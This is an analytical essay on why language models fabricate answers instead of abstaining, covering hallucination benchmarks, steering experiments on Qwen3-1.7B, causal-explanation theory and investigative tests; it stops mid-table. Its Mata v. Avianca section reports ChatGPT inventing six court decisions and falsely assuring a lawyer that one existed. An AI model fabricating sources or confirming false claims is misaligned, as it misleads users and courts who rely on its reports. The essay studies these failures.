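*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on people, places and things drawn at random from Wikidata. Each question asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. A small language model first picks out the abstentions. A program then compares each remaining reply with a reference description, and only replies that match it well enough have their three facts checked.

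Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, matched the description equally often.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the description | 38.80% | 38.80% |
| Did not match | 30.00% | 58.67% |
| Abstained | 31.20% | 2.53% |
| Facts wrong or missing in matching replies | 52.46% | 51.67% |

A reply can match the description without being correct, since both models still got about half of the requested facts wrong or left them out. But the models performed almost equally on both the details and the general description, while Gemma gave nearly twice as many replies that didn't match. If we count a match as correct, the models' hallucination rates are 49% and 96%. Robertson and colleagues report 43.64% and 60.21% because they divide by the number of questions attempted.

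OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-5 mini show the reverse pattern, with similar abstention rates but very different success when they answered. GPT-oss-20B abstained on 55.93% of questions and GPT-5 mini on 49.67%. When they answered, 49.56% of GPT-oss-20B's replies failed to match the description, compared with 7.69% of GPT-5 mini's.

The benchmark draws new questions for each run, so two models may get different ones, although each model's figures are averaged over ten runs of 150 questions. Its sorting of replies into matches, mismatches and abstentions agreed with human judgement only 79% of the time. Errors of that size could explain small differences between models, but are unlikely to explain why one abstained on 31% of questions and the other on under 3%.

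### High accuracy with frequent fabrication

The largest models show the same separation. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The company uses the hallucination rate defined above, but adds partly correct answers to the denominator. It also publishes a net score that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives zero for abstaining.

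When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Anthropic's models owed their lead to low hallucination rates, while OpenAI's and xAI's models owed their positions mainly to accuracy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon took first place. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it answered 53% of questions correctly, 14 points more than the previous best model. Its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

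OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed a similar pattern in April 2026. It set a record for accuracy at 57%, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* gives its hallucination rate as 86%, compared with 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By these figures, GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to about 37% of all questions.

Artificial Analysis released a new version of the test in October 2026 without the questions that had become too easy. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and most models score lower on it, so we shouldn't compare results across versions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answered 22% of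 the questions wrong. That is about 69% of the 32% it didn't answer correctly, which is its hallucination rate.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. The same arithmetic gives it an accuracy of about 59%. The two models compare as follows for every 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
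| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

The more accurate model gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Carbon's caution may have led it to abstain on some questions it would have answered correctly. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three on net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

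Successive models from one developer can also differ mainly in knowledge or mainly in hallucination rate. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed most of GPT-5.5's 14-point gain over GPT-5.4 to knowledge and only a modest part to fewer hallucinations. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The extra correct answers can't account for a fall that large, so Astra must have abstained or given partly correct answers much more often than Sol on the questions it didn't get fully right.

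These results show that how much a model knows does not by itself determine how often it fabricates. They are weaker evidence about causes within a single model, because different models vary in size, data and training all at once. To test whether a model's willingness to answer can change while its knowledge stays the same, an experimenter has to change part of a single model and leave the rest alone.

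### Turning abstention off inside a small model

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind, mostly on Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Kazei asked the model 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, in three groups: 143 about well-known facts, 153 about obscure facts that its training data probably contained, and 488 about matters dated after its training data ended.

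The model answered 235 questions correctly and 402 wrongly, and abstained on 147, all from the third group. It never abstained on the 153 obscure questions, though it got 102 of them wrong, so lacking an answer was not enough to make this model abstain. Nearly every question in the third group named a year, and Kazei concludes that this cue, not uncertainty about the answer, triggered the abstentions.

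Kazei next looked at the model's internal activity just before it began to write. A simple classifier trained on this activity predicted with 89.4% accuracy whether the model would abstain or give a wrong answer, compared with 82.0% for the best classifier that used only features of the question. In predicting whether an answer would be correct, the figures were 82.4% and 80.0%, a difference small enough to be noise. The activity therefore clearly improved predictions of whether the model would abstain, but added little to predictions of whether it would be right.

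Kazei also derived a steering direction from the abstention classifier. Kazei added this direction once, near the model's output and at the last token of the prompt, then let the model write its reply. The table shows the results for 30 questions from each outcome group. It gives the size of the added direction relative to the activity already there.

| Push | Abstentions that became wrong answers | Correct answers that stayed correct | Wrong answers that became abstentions |
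|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× towards answering | 77% | 93% | 10% |
| 0.3× towards answering | 53% | 100% | 0% |
| none | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.3× towards abstaining | 0% | 87% | 13% |
| 0.9× towards abstaining | 0% | 57% | 30% |
| 1.8× towards abstaining | 0% | 53% | 30% |

When Kazei pushed the model towards answering, most abstentions became fabrications and nearly all the correct answers stayed unchanged. The push could therefore change whether this model answered without destroying its stored knowledge.

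The largest of these pushes is the least reliable evidence, because some of its effect may come from its size rather than its direction. At 1.2 times the size of the model's own activity, one of three random directions also turned 16 of the 30 abstentions into wrong answers. At 0.3 times, random directions changed at most one abstention in 30.

Kazei also found two other directions with the same effect. The first came from a single sparse autoencoder feature, and Kazei trained the second to make words that open an abstention more likely. With the smaller push, the first direction turned 70% of abstentions into wrong answers while 100% of correct answers stayed correct. For the second, the figures were 77% and 93%. The separation therefore doesn't depend on the oversized push. But each group had only 30 questions, so a measured rate of 77% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 90%.

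Suppressing abstention turned at most two of the 30 abstentions into correct answers with either size of push. This is weak evidence about hidden knowledge, because all 30 questions concerned matters dated after the training data ended, so the model had little knowledge to reveal. A model that abstains about a fact it has encoded might behave differently.

Pushing towards abstention mainly changed how replies began. With the 0.9× push, 97% of the replies that were wrong without it opened with a phrase typical of an abstention, but only 30% turned out to be abstentions. When Kazei asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez* (Jacques Audiard), the model normally named Luis Llosa. With the push, it began "As of 2024" but still gave a wrong name, Miguel Ángel Martínez.

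Kazei got much the same result without changing the model's internal activity. Making the model start with the word "As" produced abstentions in 37% of cases. The direction seems to control the opening words, while the rest of the reply depends on what the model would ordinarily write after them. Nguyen and colleagues found that the sign of the commit-abstain margin nearly always matched the full reply, but their models generated their own first words. When an opening is forced, the model doesn't always go on to abstain, even if that opening normally leads to an abstention.

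The same push also made correct answers worse. With the two larger pushes, only 53–57% stayed correct, and about a third became wrong answers. Kazei says the correct answers largely resisted the push, but that seems generous when almost half were lost. In this model, Kazei separated willingness from knowledge more cleanly by suppressing abstention than by encouraging it.

Kazei also looked for a direction that would make wrong answers correct. Steering with the direction that best separated correct from incorrect replies corrected at most 17% of the wrong answers, and steering the opposite way worked equally well. Most of these changes came from a few questions on which the model was already close to choosing the right answer. This is consistent with how the two tasks differ, since a model can start an abstention in much the same way for any question but needs a particular fact to answer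 correctly.

The study is a preprint by one author, and Qwen3-1.7B graded its own replies. Two larger models checked parts of the grading. One agreed on 87% of the original replies, and the other on 85% of 60 sampled steered replies. An automated audit flagged 22 of the 400 unverified questions as having a false premise or a wrong reference answer, and another 43 as ambiguous. These errors make the exact percentages uncertain, but a wrong reference answer can't turn an abstention into an attempt.

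### Different models, different defaults

Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default. One of the 32,768 features in a sparse autoencoder was active on every abstention and could produce an abstention's opening words. No feature played the same role for wrong answers. The features most typical of wrong answers concerned the question's topic, its phrasing or the format of the reply. On this account, a fabrication is an ordinary attempt to answer in which the fact is missing.

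This is the reverse of what Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku, where features for familiar names had to suppress a default towards abstaining. However, the evidence for Qwen's default rests partly on not finding a feature for fabrication, and the autoencoder may have missed one. It captured only about half of the variation in the model's activity, and its developers trained it on the base model instead of the assistant. The 102 wrong answers to obscure questions, with no abstentions among them, are simpler evidence for the same default.

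Kazei put the same questions to Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Both models and Qwen answered between 30% and 32% correctly, but the three handled the questions they missed very differently. On questions dated after the training data ended, Llama's hallucination rate was 2.5%, Qwen's was about 63%, and Gemma's was in between.

It is doubtful that Gemma abstains by default, although Kazei groups it with Haiku as a model that does. Gemma 2 2B abstained only a handful of times on two other sets of factual questions, PopQA and TriviaQA, and Gemma 2 9B abstained on under 3% of the questions in KGHaluBench. Ferrando and colleagues showed that recognition features can cause or prevent abstention in Gemma 2, but a model could have such features and still answer most questions by default. Anyone making a claim about a model's default should also state what kind of question it covers.

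Post-training may explain the differences. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes finding questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, then training it to abstain on them. Kazei found no equivalent in the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 2. The three models also differ in architecture and pretraining data, so this comparison can't show that the extra training caused the differences.

The steering results may not generalise either. When Kazei pushed Gemma towards answering with a direction no larger than its own activity, it still abstained on at least 26 of the 30 questions it had previously declined. Ferrando and colleagues also had difficulty getting Gemma to answer by adding the known-entity direction. Kazei's Llama experiment provides little evidence on whether abstention and knowledge separate in that model, because Llama gave only 12 wrong answers to the questions dated after its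 training data ended, and the strongest pushes were about eight times the size of its activity.

### Where knowledge and willingness meet

Complete separation of the two causes would be a defect in an assistant. If a model abstained without any information about which questions it could answer, it would be as likely to abstain on those questions as on the ones it couldn't. To abstain well, a model needs some signal of whether the answer is available. Missing knowledge should then cause abstention through that signal, and a fault in the signal can cause a fabrication.

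Even Qwen's abstentions were related to whether it could answer correctly. Among the questions dated after its training data ended, it correctly answered 28% of those it attempted. When Kazei's larger push made it attempt 25 questions on which it had abstained, it got only two right. The numbers are small, and Qwen could have produced this pattern without assessing whether it could answer. A recent date in the question could trigger an abstention, and the model is also less likely to be right about recent events.

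The evidence of a usable signal is stronger for Llama. On PopQA and TriviaQA, Kazei's predictions of whether Llama's replies would be correct were 21–25 percentage points more accurate when based on the model's internal activity than when based on the question alone. Most of that advantage remained after Kazei removed the abstentions. For Qwen, the advantage was only about 4 points on PopQA and 10 on TriviaQA, and on PopQA it was not much greater for a larger Qwen model.

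Kazei also read an abstention signal from Llama's activity and calls the two signals independent. But a classifier could read each signal even if one influenced the other. Llama's information about correctness might affect whether Llama abstains, and Kazei did not test this.

Knowledge can also affect the hallucination rate while the rule for abstaining stays fixed. For example, a model might answer only when it has more than a 50% chance of being right, and always judge that chance accurately. On a set of 100 questions, it starts with a 60% chance of being right on 50 of them and a 10% chance on the other 50. The table shows the expected results if its knowledge then improved in either of two ways.

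| Chance of being right | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on half, 10% on half | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| 90% on half, 10% on half | 45 | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| 60% on all | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% |

Better knowledge of familiar subjects lowers the hallucination rate, while partial knowledge of unfamiliar ones raises it to the maximum, even though accuracy doubles. A model with both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate, such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Fable 5.1, is therefore not necessarily reckless, because it may have partial knowledge of many subjects. The arithmetic doesn't show that this explains either model's results, but benchmark totals alone can't rule it out.

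Partial knowledge also makes it harder to choose between answering and abstaining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can abstain, but a model with some knowledge has to estimate how reliable its answer is. This may be why a very small model can have a low hallucination rate. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

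The larger models in KGHaluBench showed partial knowledge, usually recognising the subject but still getting details wrong. Among replies that weren't abstentions, the share that failed to match the description fell from about 55% for small models to 12% for large commercial ones. The share of requested facts that were wrong or missing fell much less, from a little over 50% to about 27%. Recognising the subject could have made the large models willing to answer, but Robertson and colleagues did not test what caused the replies.

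The same partial familiarity could also supply the wrong answer. In Kazei's study, four of Qwen's five most confident wrong answers were about obscure facts that its training data probably contained. Asked for the chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974, it named Konrad Adenauer instead of Willy Brandt. Asked for the 27th president of the United States, it named Theodore Roosevelt, the 26th, instead of William Howard Taft. Knowing something about German chancellors or American presidents gives a model a plausible name to offer. That knowledge may help explain both why it answers instead of abstaining and why its answer is wrong, although Kazei did not test this.

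Fluent recall may also suppress abstention. If a name easily reaches the top of the model's scores, it may outweigh an apology whether or not it is the right name. Llama's 12 wrong replies in Kazei's study look a little like this, because they opened with words such as "I'm not aware of" and then gave an answer. But a reply can change course for other reasons, including a habit of adding something helpful after an apology. None of these studies tested the idea directly, which would require varying how easily a wrong answer came to the model while keeping its knowledge of the true answer and its recognition of the subject the same.

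## Which comparison fits a given incident?

When Kazei asked who was chancellor of West Germany from 1969 to 1974, Qwen3-1.7B named Konrad Adenauer. An investigator could compare that reply with the correct answer, "Willy Brandt", or with "I don't know", and may find a different cause with each. Which comparison fits depends on what the person seeking an explanation wants to know, what the model could have done, and what it ought to have done.

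### What the person asking wants to know

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller treats explanation as part of a conversation in which the explainer has to consider what the other person already believes. People often leave the foil unstated, and listeners infer it from wording and tone.

People mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them, so the foil is usually what they expected. Someone who has seen an assistant abstain will want to know why it didn't this time. If they got the right answer from it yesterday, they will want to know what changed, which could be the wording of the question or the model version.

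The foil also needs a history similar to the fact's. Miller quotes Lipton's warning that when the histories are too different, "we do not know where to begin". A difference between two replies from one model is therefore easier to explain than a difference between models from different developers.

### What the model could have done

A model with fixed weights, a fixed prompt and fixed random choices can produce only one reply, so if we say it "could have" replied differently, we have to specify what may change. A sensible rule for judging a reply is to let the model's behaviour change but keep the facts it has encoded and the tools it has fixed.

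Suppose someone asks a model for a private person's birthday, which it never encoded and can't look up. It can give the right date only by luck, however careful it is. It can abstain without knowing the date, so abstention is the alternative that a change in behaviour could have produced. "It never learned the date" still correctly explains why the model didn't give the true answer, and that explanation is useful to someone choosing training data. But it is a weak criticism of the reply, because a model that happened to guess the right date would have behaved no better.

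Some models, such as Qwen3-1.7B, would need further training to abstain on such a question. That training would still change how the model responds when it lacks a fact, without teaching it the fact, as when Gekhman and colleagues relabelled unknown examples with "I don't know".

If the model could have looked up the date with a search tool, the natural comparison is with a reply based on that search. Abstention is the right comparison only if the search would have failed.

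If the model could have recalled the fact, its fabrication is better compared with answering correctly than with abstaining. Suppose a model names the wrong band for the debut at the Boardwalk, but would have named Oasis if it had written out some reasoning first. Abstaining would also have been a failure, because the model could have given the right answer. Comparing the fabrication with the right answer leads the investigator to ask what blocked or overrode the model's recall.

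Abstention remains relevant even then, because a false answer usually does more harm than abstaining. Someone who acted on the wrong answer can fairly ask why the model gave no warning. But investigators who asked only that question could recommend more caution for a model that already had the answer.

A model can encode a fact without being able to recall it in this sense. For example, it might produce the fact only after reading the opening of the relevant Wikipedia article, which the user didn't provide. If the model can't recall an encoded fact even with thinking, abstention is the more realistic alternative. An investigator has to test which situation applies, because the reply alone doesn't show it.

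### What the model ought to have done

People investigating a false answer don't ask why the model didn't answer in verse, although it could have. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) discusses a student who fails a test. She would have avoided the F if she had drunk less the night before, or if a lion had eaten the teacher. Both claims may be true, but only the first is worth her attention.

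Hitchcock and Knobe argue that norms guide this selection. These norms include what usually happens, moral and institutional rules, and how a device is supposed to work. When something abnormal happens, people imagine a more normal event in its place. They call the abnormal event a cause if the more normal one would have changed the outcome.

One experiment used a story about a receptionist's pens. Administrative assistants may take them but professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and the receptionist then has none left for an important message. Either of them could have prevented the problem by not taking a pen. People rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each had caused the problem, and the average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant.

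People make these judgments even when there is no one to blame. In another story, a machine short-circuits because two wires touch a battery at the same time, although the design allows only the black wire to touch it. Average agreement that the red wire caused the short circuit was 4.9, compared with 2.7 for the black wire. We can also judge a language model's reply against what the model is supposed to do without treating the model as a moral agent.

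What the model should have done depends on the task. If a user asks for a best guess, abstaining would ignore the request, so the natural comparison for a wrong guess is a better guess. If a medical reference service promises to give only answers it can support, any unsupported answer breaks that promise, so abstention is a suitable comparison even if the model could have recalled the correct answer under other conditions.

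People can also disagree about norms while agreeing about everything else. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) describe flowers that die in hot weather while their owner is away and her neighbour doesn't water them. The flowers would have lived if the weather had been different or if the neighbour had watered them, but philosophers disagree about whether the neighbour's omission was a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock represent such disputes by adding a "normality ordering" to a causal model, which ranks possible situations by how normal they are. Two people can then accept the same causal model but name different causes because they rank the situations differently.

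A developer's failure to train a model to abstain is an omission of the same kind. Whether it counts as a cause of a fabrication depends partly on whether we expect developers to train for abstention. McDonald (2024), in *Norms in Actual Causation*, argues that the influence of norms on people's judgments doesn't support the view that causation itself depends on norms. If she is right, the choice of norm affects which causes people single out, and the omission may be a cause whatever we expect of developers. Either way, an investigator has to justify singling it out.

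### The invented decisions in Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart injured his knee on a flight from El Salvador in August 2019. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel, gives passengers two years to sue, but Mata filed this suit in February 2022. His lawyers argued that Avianca's bankruptcy had "tolled", or paused, the time limit.

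One of them, Steven Schwartz, researched the argument with ChatGPT. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, describes the exchange in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the time limit. It replied that the answer depended on the country, then stated that a bankruptcy filing does pause the limit, but cited no cases. Schwartz then asked for case law, specific holdings and "more cases", and ChatGPT invented some cases. The lawyers' filing cited six decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

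On the same day as the sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Castel (2023) dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late. He found the reasoning in *Ireland v. AMR Corporation et al* (2014) persuasive. That decision, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York, had rejected the same argument from another airline passenger. According to *Ireland*, the few courts to rule on the convention's time limit considered it fairly well settled that nothing could suspend it.

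Each of Schwartz's requests needs its own comparison:

| Request | ChatGPT's reply | A true reply | An abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| argue that bankruptcy tolls the limit | it does | "Courts have rejected this argument" | "I don't know how courts have ruled" |
| show federal cases that held this | invented cases | "There seem to be none" | "I know of no such case" |
| is *Varghese*, one of the invented cases, real? | yes | "No" | "I can't confirm that it is" |

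The correct answer to the request for cases is nearly the same as abstaining. Castel's rulings make it likely that there was no real example for ChatGPT to find, though they don't prove that no federal court ever accepted the argument. If no such case existed, ignorance of one is a poor explanation for the fabrication, and the investigator should ask why ChatGPT supplied cases at all.

ChatGPT named no cases when Schwartz asked only for an argument but invented some when he asked for cases, so by the difference condition the new request helps explain the change. It doesn't explain why ChatGPT invented cases instead of replying "I know of no such case". The features that made ChatGPT answer rather than abstain would have to explain that, and the court had no evidence about them.

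The two foils don't match exactly, because a fuller reply would have warned Schwartz that a federal court had rejected his argument in 2014. ChatGPT would have had to recall *Ireland* or look it up to give that warning, so its knowledge matters again here.

When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, abstaining and answering correctly would have been completely different replies. ChatGPT replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in two legal databases. If it had abstained by saying "I can't confirm that it is," Schwartz would have known to check, and if it had correctly said "No," he would have known that the case was fake.

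Castel made a different comparison because he had to decide whether to punish the lawyers. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but court rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* without finding it, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases it cited. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca questioned the cases. They did not start to admit it until more than two months later, and he imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

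The lawyers' conduct explains why the false cases reached the court and stayed there, but not why ChatGPT invented them. Hitchcock and Knobe describe a similar case, in which a factory machine breaks down because nobody oiled it. Either Lauren or Jane could have oiled it, but it was Lauren's job. On a scale from 0 to 6, people's average agreement that Lauren caused the breakdown was 3.34, compared with 0.37 for Jane. Checking the citations was the lawyers' job, so a court naturally focuses on them. OpenAI can't rely on every user to check, so its investigation should focus on the chatbot's reply.

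### Questions with false premises

Schwartz's request assumed that supporting cases existed. Other questions contain false premises too, such as "In what year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" Curie won two, so there is no correct year to compare with a fabricated one. We can still compare the fabricated year with a reply that corrects the premise, such as "She won only two."

An abstention's wording determines how close it comes to that reply. "I don't know which year it was" leaves the false premise in place, whereas "I don't know of a third prize" casts doubt on it. In the Mata case, when Schwartz couldn't find *Varghese*, he supposed that it might be unpublished or hard to access. If ChatGPT had replied only that it couldn't retrieve the citations, he might have drawn the same conclusion about all the cases.

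The earlier test of what the model could have done also applies here. If a model can recall that Curie won two prizes, we should compare its false answer with the correction and ask why it accepted the premise. If the question concerns an obscure or invented person, the model usually can't establish that the person doesn't exist. Haiku's reply that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure called Michael Batkin was about the best answer available. For such questions, abstaining and answering correctly are nearly the same.

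Studies that sort replies only into answers and abstentions can misclassify such corrections, as with Ministral 3B's reply about Labour's key figures.

### Choosing a convenient cause

If the choice of comparison affects which cause an investigator reports, a developer can choose the comparison that leads to the least embarrassing cause. When a model fabricates an answer about a fact it never encoded, the developer could truthfully say that no model knows everything. This explains why the model didn't answer correctly, but it draws attention away from training that may have rewarded guessing. If the model could have recalled the fact, the developer could instead promise to make the model more cautious, without mentioning that it had failed to use an answer it already had.

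Miller's survey gives some support to this worry, noting that people use explanations to persuade and to assign blame, and that the explainer and the questioner can have different goals. Miller suggests that an AI system might sometimes do better to give a less likely but more convincing explanation if the aim is to make people act in some positive way. Doing so would defeat the purpose of an incident report.

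Halpern and Hitchcock's partial answer is that once an investigator has chosen suitable variables, there is an objectively correct account of how changing one affects the others. People can also give reasons for or against a choice of norms, as a lawyer must when arguing about who caused some harm. So if a developer claims that nobody should have expected the model to abstain, an investigator can ask the developer to justify that claim.

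The choice of variables can also hide a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a causal model of a forest fire can't identify an unattended campfire as the cause if it has no variable for campfires. Likewise, investigators who leave out how the developer rewarded answers in training can't discover that those rewards contributed to a fabrication.

An incident report should therefore compare the fabrication with both abstaining and answering correctly, give the evidence on whether each alternative was available, and list the possible causes that nobody examined. Readers could then see which question the developer had left unanswered. A developer could still withhold evidence, since outsiders often can't inspect the model or its training data.

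A report on Haiku's reply about Karpathy could state that the model could have abstained, since suppressing its recognition features eventually made it do so. The report could also state that nobody has established whether the model could have given a true title.

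## How can an investigator test which explanation holds?

An investigator with access to Haiku could learn a lot about its reply on Karpathy from a few dozen more prompts. It makes sense to start with the easiest tests and change one thing at a time.

| Step | Informative result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Repeat the original prompt | mostly the same false answer | the error was not a rare accident of sampling | its cause |
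| 2. Permit abstention explicitly | the model abstains | it could have abstained without learning anything new | whether it could have answered correctly |
| 3. Rephrase the question about ten ways, without hints | the true answer appears repeatedly | the model can recall the fact | whether the first wording blocked recall or something overrode it |
| 4a. Give a passage like the training text | the model completes it correctly | the model has encoded the fact | whether the passage gave the answer away |
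| 4b. Allow extra thinking | the true answer appears | the model could have reached it | whether it recalled the fact or inferred it |
| 5. Supply the fact | the answer is still false | a missing or unrecalled fact can't be the whole explanation | whether the model misread the question or something overrode the fact |
| 6. Change internal activity | the chosen output measure moves | the changed component affects that contrast | whether it matters on other prompts |

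### Tests that use only the model's replies

The investigator should first check that the answer is false. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found question sets with incomplete answer keys. One key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a model that answers mathematics, which is also correct, is marked wrong. If the answer is false, the investigator should then repeat the prompt with the same model version, instructions and settings. If some of the new replies are correct, random sampling helps explain why the original one was wrong, but not why the false answer was so likely.

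An investigator can give the model permission to abstain by adding an instruction such as "If uncertain, say: I don't know". This test needs two controls. Questions that the model normally answers correctly show whether the instruction makes it abstain on everything, and questions about invented people show whether it follows the instruction at all. If Haiku, with permission, abstained about Karpathy's papers but still named Jordan's sport, we would know that it could have abstained about Karpathy with the knowledge it already had.

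Rephrasing the question is a valid test only if the new wording adds no clues. An investigator could ask "Which papers has Andrej Karpathy co-written?" but not "What is Karpathy's paper on describing images?", because mentioning the topic might supply the link that the model failed to make.

The passage in step 4 should resemble the training text in which the fact probably appeared. For a publication, this could be a reference list that reads "Karpathy, A. and Fei-Fei, L. (2015)." and stops before the title. Calderon and colleagues also follow their passages with a direct question, because a model trained to answer questions may continue a passage plausibly without stating the fact. To check for guessing, the investigator can replace Karpathy's name with someone else's. If the model still gives the same title, the co-author and the year were enough to produce it.

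Extra thinking comes after the passage because it lets the model infer an answer as well as recall one. How much this matters depends on the fact. A model might find a capital by ruling out other cities, but it could hardly deduce the exact wording of a paper's title.

In step 5, the investigator should supply the fact itself rather than search results, which might not contain it. A correct reply is weak evidence that the model had already encoded the fact, because the model can copy the answer from the prompt either way.

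### Rephrasing and permission in two models

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) developed the second and third steps into a way of labelling errors. They had reviewed 91 papers on hallucination, 15% of which concluded that models needed outside knowledge. Most of those papers had never tested whether the errors persisted when the wording, instructions or sampling settings changed.

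For each question that a model got wrong, Kim and colleagues collected its replies to many versions of the prompt, none of which added information. They then gave the question one of three labels:

- It is a semantic illusion if at least one reply is correct.
- It is a case of expressed uncertainty if no reply is correct but at least one admits uncertainty, by abstaining or by hedging a guess.
- It is a confabulation if every reply is a false answer with no expression of uncertainty.

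The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and the questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Kim and colleagues combined up to 30 paraphrases with five sampling settings and three instructions that asked only for an answer. They then repeated the labelling with a fourth instruction, which told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. With ten paraphrases, the labels divided the errors as follows:

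| Instructions | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| answer only | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| answer only, plus permission to abstain | 4% | 64% | 32% |

Permission to abstain removed almost nine in ten of the confabulations, but a single "I don't know" under any version of the prompt is enough for the new label. The table therefore shows that the models could abstain on most of these questions, but not that permission reliably made them do so.

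The share of semantic illusions stayed steady largely because of the definitions. Once a model has answered a question correctly, the question remains a semantic illusion whatever else the model does, so adding an instruction can raise this share but can't lower it. Permission to abstain may have led the models to abstain on many of these questions, but the labels would not show it. An investigator should therefore record separately whether the model ever answered correctly and whether it ever abstained, because the two results concern different foils.

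The labels also describe questions rather than the replies that prompted the investigation. Most of the questions that counted as expressed uncertainty in the second round had been confabulations in the first, meaning the model had originally stated a false answer as fact. Those original replies were still hallucinations, although Kim and colleagues are right that a reply that admits uncertainty is not one.

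### Why "confabulation" is only an upper bound

A question counts as a confabulation if none of the prompt versions the researchers tried produced the true answer. Another version might have succeeded, so the share of confabulations is at most an upper bound on the share of facts the model can't produce. When Kim and colleagues added more paraphrases, between 18% and 24% of apparent confabulations turned out to be semantic illusions. Their prompts also left out the source passages that Calderon and colleagues used, so some confabulations may be recall failures.

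Lucky guesses create the opposite error. Suppose a question has 20 plausible answers and a model with no relevant knowledge picks one at random each time. Over ten independent tries, it has a 40% chance of being right at least once, and the question would then count as a semantic illusion. A correct answer that recurs across several wordings of the question is much better evidence of knowledge than one that appears once.

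Kim and colleagues recommend about ten paraphrases, because labels based on that many agreed well with labels based on all 30. That number suits a survey of many questions better than an investigation of one incident. For the median semantic illusion, only 17% of paraphrases produced the true answer in Gemma and 13% in Llama. If paraphrases succeeded or failed independently, all ten would fail on such a question about 16% of the time in Gemma and 25% in Llama. With 30 paraphrases, all would fail less than 2% of the time in either model.

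### Do the labels predict what corrects an error?

Kim and colleagues used the labels to evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Methods that estimate the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 2–4% of the confabulations. Methods that added outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected. Kim and colleagues suggest that success depends on whether the added material contains the missing fact.

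Confabulations that the model still produced when it was allowed to abstain were also harder to detect. The uncertainty-based methods missed about half of them, compared with about a third of those in the first round.

The difference in correction rates supports the view that the labels separate two kinds of error, but it is not fully independent evidence. Kim and colleagues, like Simhi and colleagues, had selected one group of errors because a small change corrected them. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods were given only the original questions, and that the difference also appeared for methods that use no paraphrasing. This shows that the methods did not rely on the labels, but one group of errors had still been selected for being easy to correct.

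### The output measure fixes the foil

An investigator with access to the weights can use activation patching to find out which parts of the model led it to fabricate an answer instead of abstaining or answering correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the result depends on which prompts the experimenter compares and how they measure the output. Here, the choice of measure determines which of the two alternatives, abstaining or answering correctly, the patch can help explain.

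Here is an invented example. A model wrongly names Blur when someone asks which band made its debut at the Boardwalk. Just before it replies, "Blur" has a score of 11, "Oasis" has 9, and "I", the start of an abstention, has 6. All other tokens score lower. The investigator makes two separate patches:

- Component A gets its activity from a run about an invented club, in which the model abstained.
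- Component B gets its activity from a run with a reworded question, which the model answered correctly.

| Run | "Blur" | "Oasis" | "I" | Commit-abstain margin | "Blur" minus "Oasis" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 11 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
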